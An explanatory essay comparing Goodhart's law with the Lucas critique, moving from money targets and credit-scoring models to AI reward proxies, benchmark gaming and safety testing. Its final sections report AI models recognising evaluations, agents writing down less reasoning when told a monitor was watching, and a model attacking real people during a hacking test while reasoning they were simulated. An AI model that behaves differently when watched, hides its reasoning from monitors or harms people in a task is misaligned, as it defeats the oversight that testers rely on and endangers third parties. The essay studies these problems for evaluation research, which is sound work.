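However, his definition of the "core" is narrower than Lucas's argument. The households in the tax example spent more because their long-run income had risen. They had no target to meet and nothing to gain from any particular figure. Goodhart's law is more general than the Lucas critique in that it covers officials who make their own statistics look better, but less general in that it does not cover a forecast that fails without any attempt at control.

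Smith also denies that the law generalises the Lucas critique, but for a different reason. He thinks the law's broad wording is false. Governments have promoted hand-washing because it is associated with less disease, and it still is. Similarly, people drive less when petrol is expensive, including when a tax makes it so. These are good counterexamples to the word "any". They work because washing removes germs and drivers pay the tax, so the authority is acting on a cause. When a reader objected that large enough rewards for hand-washing would lead people to misreport it, Smith agreed that people already do, but said that false reports are few compared with the real improvement.

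Yet Smith's remark about the thermostat weakens his example. If a law made everybody wash their hands equally often, the correlation between washing and disease would disappear because no group would wash less than another, though washing would protect people as well as before. The causal effect survives in his cases, but Goodhart's sentence is about an observed regularity. In the petrol example, drivers may respond more strongly to a tax they expect to last than to a price that might fall next month, so an economist who relied on past price changes could still get the size of the effect wrong.

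Steele calls the law "somewhat more pessimistic" than the critique. Lucas offered forecasters a remedy, whereas Goodhart predicted collapse and suggested no remedy. Steele allows that Goodhart may have overstated his case for effect, and quotes a more careful passage that is very nearly the Lucas critique. In it, Goodhart says that past relationships depended on the policy aims of their time and might not continue if policy changed. The law is more pessimistic mostly because it is an aphorism, while the critique is a theoretical argument. Where evasion follows from costs and incentives, as in the banking model, an authority worried about Goodhart's law could in principle use Lucas's remedy, provided that it can estimate the costs.

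### What the distinction means for inflation targeting

Central banks later abandoned most of their money targets. Goodhart's encyclopedia entry repeats a remark attributed to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Many central banks now target inflation itself. According to Goodhart's *Monetary Regimes Then and Now* (2016), inflation became the accepted measure of a central bank's success only after "considerable soul-searching".

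Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that Goodhart's law is about proxies, and that it is a misreading to think every target ruins the measure it uses. If every target did, inflation targeting would have the same defect as money targeting. A thermostat targets the temperature it measures, and this doesn't make temperature a worse measure. The number of smallpox infections likewise remains a good guide for anyone trying to eliminate smallpox. Goodhart was not against targets as such, since he advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, as Davies notes in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*.

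Targeting the goal closes the gap that let banks escape the corset, though a price index is itself an imperfect measure of what people pay. But it doesn't address the Lucas critique. Because interest rates act with a delay, the bank has to forecast the effect of each possible rate. Suppose its model is based on years when people expected inflation to continue at last year's rate. If people now trust the new target and expect 2%, a burst of high inflation will fade sooner than the model predicts. The bank will then raise rates too far, making the mistake Lucas described even though no indicator has failed.

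A successful inflation target also makes the correlation disappear. If the bank uses everything it knows to keep its forecast at 2%, inflation will miss the target only because of events the bank did not foresee. The misses will then be uncorrelated with anything the bank knew in advance, such as money growth or unemployment. A critic looking at the data might conclude that these variables had no influence on inflation, when the bank had been offsetting their influence.

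Inflation targeting can also produce a failure that involves both claims, although nobody evades anything. Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, suggested that the Federal Reserve set policy by the market's forecasts of inflation, which economists can infer from the prices of inflation-linked bonds. Smith objected that those prices would come to reflect mainly what investors expected the Federal Reserve to do. For example, a shock might be about to raise inflation to 4% unless the central bank acts. If investors trust it to act, bond prices will imply 2%, and a bank that looks only at the bonds will see no problem and leave interest rates alone. Investors who realise this will expect 4%, which would prompt the bank to raise rates and bring the forecast down again. Smith thought prices and policy might settle down or become more volatile. Because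 the bank knows more about its own next decision than investors do, he preferred that it use its own forecasts, one for each decision it might take, which are the forecasts to which the Lucas critique applies.

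## What the distinction explains about AI systems and proxies

Chrystal and Mizen wrote about monetary policy, and later writers made the connection to AI, mostly in passing. Manheim and Garrabrant listed the Lucas critique in a footnote among ideas closely related to Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, say much the same, and Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe the gaming of AI metrics as related to the critique. None of them divides AI's problems into control and forecasting, so treating the training of an AI system as a control problem and its testing as a forecasting problem goes beyond what these writers argue. The division doesn't suit every case, since prediction models that people can game involve both control and forecasting.

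### A prediction model that people can game

Lenders use machine learning to decide who gets credit. Suppose a lender fits a model to past borrowers, who had no reason to disguise anything, and then publishes it. New applicants can see which facts raise their scores and can alter them at a cost. Hennessy and Goodhart analysed this situation. With a single input x, the outcome the lender wants to predict is

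$$y = \alpha + \beta x + \varepsilon$$

and an applicant who alters x by an amount a pays (c/2)a². Each unit of alteration adds β to the score, so β takes the place of the penalty t in the earlier model of the corset, and the best alteration is

$$a = \frac{\beta}{c}$$

A lender who keeps using the old coefficients will then overestimate the outcome by β × β/c, or β²/c. If β = 2 and c = 4, each applicant spends 0.5 to change x by 0.5, which makes their score too high by 1.

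Statisticians often limit the size of a model's coefficients to keep the model from fitting accidents in the training data. Ridge regression limits the sum of their squares. If all inputs are equally hard to alter, the error from gaming is that same sum divided by c, so a tighter limit also reduces gaming. Lasso regression limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This sum equals the error from gaming when each input is very easy to alter by up to one unit but too hard to alter further, because everybody then alters every input by one unit.

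Averaging several models helps for a similar reason. Suppose one model has a coefficient of 2 on income and 0 on savings, while another has 0 on income and 2 on savings. Their average has a coefficient of 1 on each, so the sum of the squared coefficients falls from 4 to 2. With c = 4, the error falls from 1 to 0.5, and each applicant's spending on alterations falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

Hennessy and Goodhart also show how to eliminate the error if the lender knows the costs. For each candidate set of coefficients, the lender works out how past borrowers would have altered their inputs in response, and puts those altered inputs into the training data. It then keeps the candidate that fits best. In the example, everybody alters x by the same amount, so the slope stays at 2 and the intercept falls by 1. If the cost depends on the percentage alteration instead, people with a larger x alter it by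 more, so the slope has to change. With the same numbers, it falls to about 1.46. Applicants inflate x by 37%, so the effective slope is still 2 (1.46 × 1.37).

Applicants still alter their inputs under this remedy, because anyone who stopped would score lower than an identical applicant who didn't. Their spending achieves nothing, but the lender doesn't bear the cost, so it limits its coefficients less tightly than a planner who counted the applicants' costs would.

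As with the corset, both Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique apply. The regularity shifts once the lender uses it to allocate credit, as Goodhart's law predicts. The lender also makes the error Lucas criticised, because it estimated its coefficients before there was a published scoring rule but used them to forecast outcomes under one. Hennessy and Goodhart adopt Lucas's remedy, structural modelling, and present their method as a way to apply it in machine learning, as the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde had recommended.

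The two claims still describe different kinds of damage. If all applicants face the same cost, every score is too high by 1 and the ranking doesn't change. A lender that accepts the top fifth still picks the same people, but a lender that uses the scores to forecast its losses gets them wrong. Now suppose that half the applicants have a low cost of altering x (c = 2) and half have a high one (c = 8). Their scores rise by 2 and 0.5 respectively, so some of the first group overtake better applicants and the score also ranks applicants less accurately. Subtracting the average error of 1.25 from every score would leave half of them 0.75 too high and half 0.75 too low.

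In cross-validation, the usual check on a model, a statistician fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that this fails to detect the error from gaming, because the borrowers in the test portion applied before the model existed and had no opportunity to game it.

### Training as a control problem

The applicants had to know something about the scoring rule, but a proxy used to train an AI system can fail without anyone knowing or expecting anything. A developer cannot write a formula for a good answer, so one common solution is to train a second model to predict people's ratings and to use its predictions as a reward for the language model. The reward is the developer's control indicator, as M3 was the Bank of England's. Training adjusts the language model towards whatever earns more reward, so if the second model overrates long answers,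 the answers get longer. Nobody has to forecast what the developer will do next, just as the central bank in the earlier example could make a correlation disappear without changing anybody's expectations.

Manheim and Garrabrant identified four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal:

- **Regressional:** selecting high scores also selects favourable errors, so the goal is lower than the scores suggest.
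- **Extremal:** optimisation reaches extreme cases, unlike those in which the proxy and the goal moved together.
- **Causal:** an intervention changes the proxy by a route that doesn't lead to the goal, as when a teacher alters students' marks.
- **Adversarial:** people with other goals respond to the proxy, as the banks did under the corset.

The Lucas critique most naturally describes the adversarial mechanism, in which somebody responds to the authority's rule. Selection alone can produce the regressional mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional mechanism unavoidable because no proxy is exact, but how much it matters depends on the proxy's errors.

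### When more optimisation harms the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy as

$$M = G + \xi$$

where G is the goal and ξ is the error. To represent optimisation, they keep only the options whose M exceeds some threshold and then raise the threshold. Suppose that the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. Strict selection raises the average goal from 0.5 to 0.9, where it stays. However far the threshold rises after that, any further gain in the proxy is entirely error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which more optimisation is useless. In the strong form it is harmful.

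Which form occurs depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. If the goal and the errors both follow normal distributions, the proxy would still be informative if a developer kept only the best-scoring option in 50 billion. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to keep at least the top 14%. With a correlation of 0.9, that minimum rises to 49%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

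These figures assume that the errors have nothing to do with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption in two cases. In one, the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, with variances v and w and a covariance of k between them. If the goal varies more than the errors do, then at a high threshold m the average goal among the selected options is approximately

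$$\frac{v + k}{v + w + 2k}\,m$$

With v = 4, w = 1 and no covariance, this is 0.8m. It falls to 0.71m if errors tend to be larger when the goal is high (k = 1), and rises to m if they tend to be smaller (k = −1). In all three cases the goal keeps improving as the threshold rises, even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected options goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. A developer who watched only the correlation would stop optimising too early.

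In their other case, very large errors are much more common, and they occur mainly when the goal is low. An automatic essay grader would behave like this if a few terrible essays fooled it completely. The average goal is 1 before any selection. At a high threshold it is approximately

$$\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}$$

where η is the smallest possible error and a higher b makes large errors rarer. With η = 1 and b = 3, a threshold of 100 leaves an average goal of 0.0001, and further optimisation drives it towards zero, its minimum. With b = 4 the average is 0.000001. It may seem odd that the goal falls faster when large errors are rarer. The reason is that a huge error then requires an exceptionally low goal, so selecting for such errors also selects exceptionally bad options.

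This single constructed example proves that optimising a proxy can push the goal to its minimum, but not that this usually happens. To know which case applied, a developer would need information about the errors in the highest-scoring outputs, but Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that in practice people observe neither the goal nor the error directly.

### Benchmarks as targets and as forecasts

Whole companies can also optimise a proxy. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which six AI developers compete over 40 rounds. Each model has six capabilities, including reasoning, coding and safety, and is scored on 13 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The benchmarks reward a different mix of capabilities from the one that the simulation's 51 groups of consumers need. Developers cannot see exactly how much each benchmark weights each capability, but they learn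 about this from their scores. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's score on each benchmark and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs most resemble what that benchmark rewards. The gap opens when developers discover that working on benchmarks raises scores faster than working on what consumers need.

Consumers can be better off even when the gap between a benchmark score and their satisfaction widens. Suppose a benchmark weights reasoning at 80% and safety at 20%, while consumers care about them equally. A developer who improves reasoning by 10 points raises the score by 8 and satisfaction by 5, so consumers gain although the gap widens by 3. If the developer neglects safety in the process and it falls by 12 points, the score still rises by 5.6 but satisfaction falls by 1, so the proxy has risen while the goal has fallen.

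Dave and colleagues then had the evaluator withhold the benchmarks' questions and weights. The gap shrank on most benchmarks but widened on a few, depending on which capabilities gained weight in the private versions. The researchers present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and acknowledge that its structure partly determines the gap, so the results don't show how large the problem is in the real market.

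Lucas advised governments to explain their rules. An evaluator who withholds a benchmark does the opposite, hoping to prevent a response rather than predict it. Hennessy and Goodhart's lender is closer to Lucas, since it publishes its rule and corrects for how applicants respond.

### Testing as a forecasting problem

A buyer treats a benchmark score as a forecast of how well a model will do the buyer's own work. Safety testers likewise put a model in staged situations, record how often it does something harmful and use the result to predict how it will behave with real users. In Lucas's terms, the test conditions are like the old policy regime and ordinary use is like the new one. The rate of harmful acts in tests, like the 10% of a temporary tax cut that households spent in the first year, is accurate for the conditions in which it was measured but may be wrong elsewhere. The analogy is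 loose, because Lucas's households were choosing their best response to a policy, while a model might behave differently in tests and in use simply because its training happened to have that effect.

The forecast is more likely to fail if a model can tell when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

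That figure describes what the model considered, and a model can suspect a test without changing its behavior. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and misbehaves in 2% of all runs. If it misbehaves equally often whether or not it suspects a test, 2% is also a good forecast for ordinary use. It could also misbehave in 1% of the runs in which it suspects a test and in 26% of the others. The overall rate would still be 2% (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 26%), but if the model suspects nothing in ordinary use, the correct forecast is 26%.

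Testers could tell these possibilities apart by keeping the task the same and changing what the model believes. Comparing runs with and without suspicion would work less well, because in 50 runs they could expect only two without it, and those two might involve unusual tasks. OpenAI, another AI company, tried something similar to the first method when it told its AI agents that a monitor was watching. 凤凰网科技 reports that the agents then wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning. This was a change in conduct, though writing less is not in itself misconduct.

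Anthropic has published a measure that comes closer to linking suspicion with conduct. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how it works. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states to review transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 36% and Claude Opus 5 in 32%. But the choice might be trivial or serious, and awareness might improve or worsen the model's conduct. As cheema objects, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

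An incident in July 2026 shows why a model's own account of its situation may not explain its behaviour. During an AISI test of hacking ability, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the incident. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a sincere belief that nobody was real is unlikely to explain all the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

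Good conduct in a test is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but it may not if the models behave well only when they suspect a test. Further training on similar scenarios could make the cause harder to identify, because good conduct in the test would then be a target as well as a basis for forecasts.

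Lucas's remedy suggests that testers would need to measure how a model's behavior depends on what it believes about its situation, and what it is likely to believe in ordinary use. If a model suspects it is being tested as often during real work as during tests, it might behave much the same in both.
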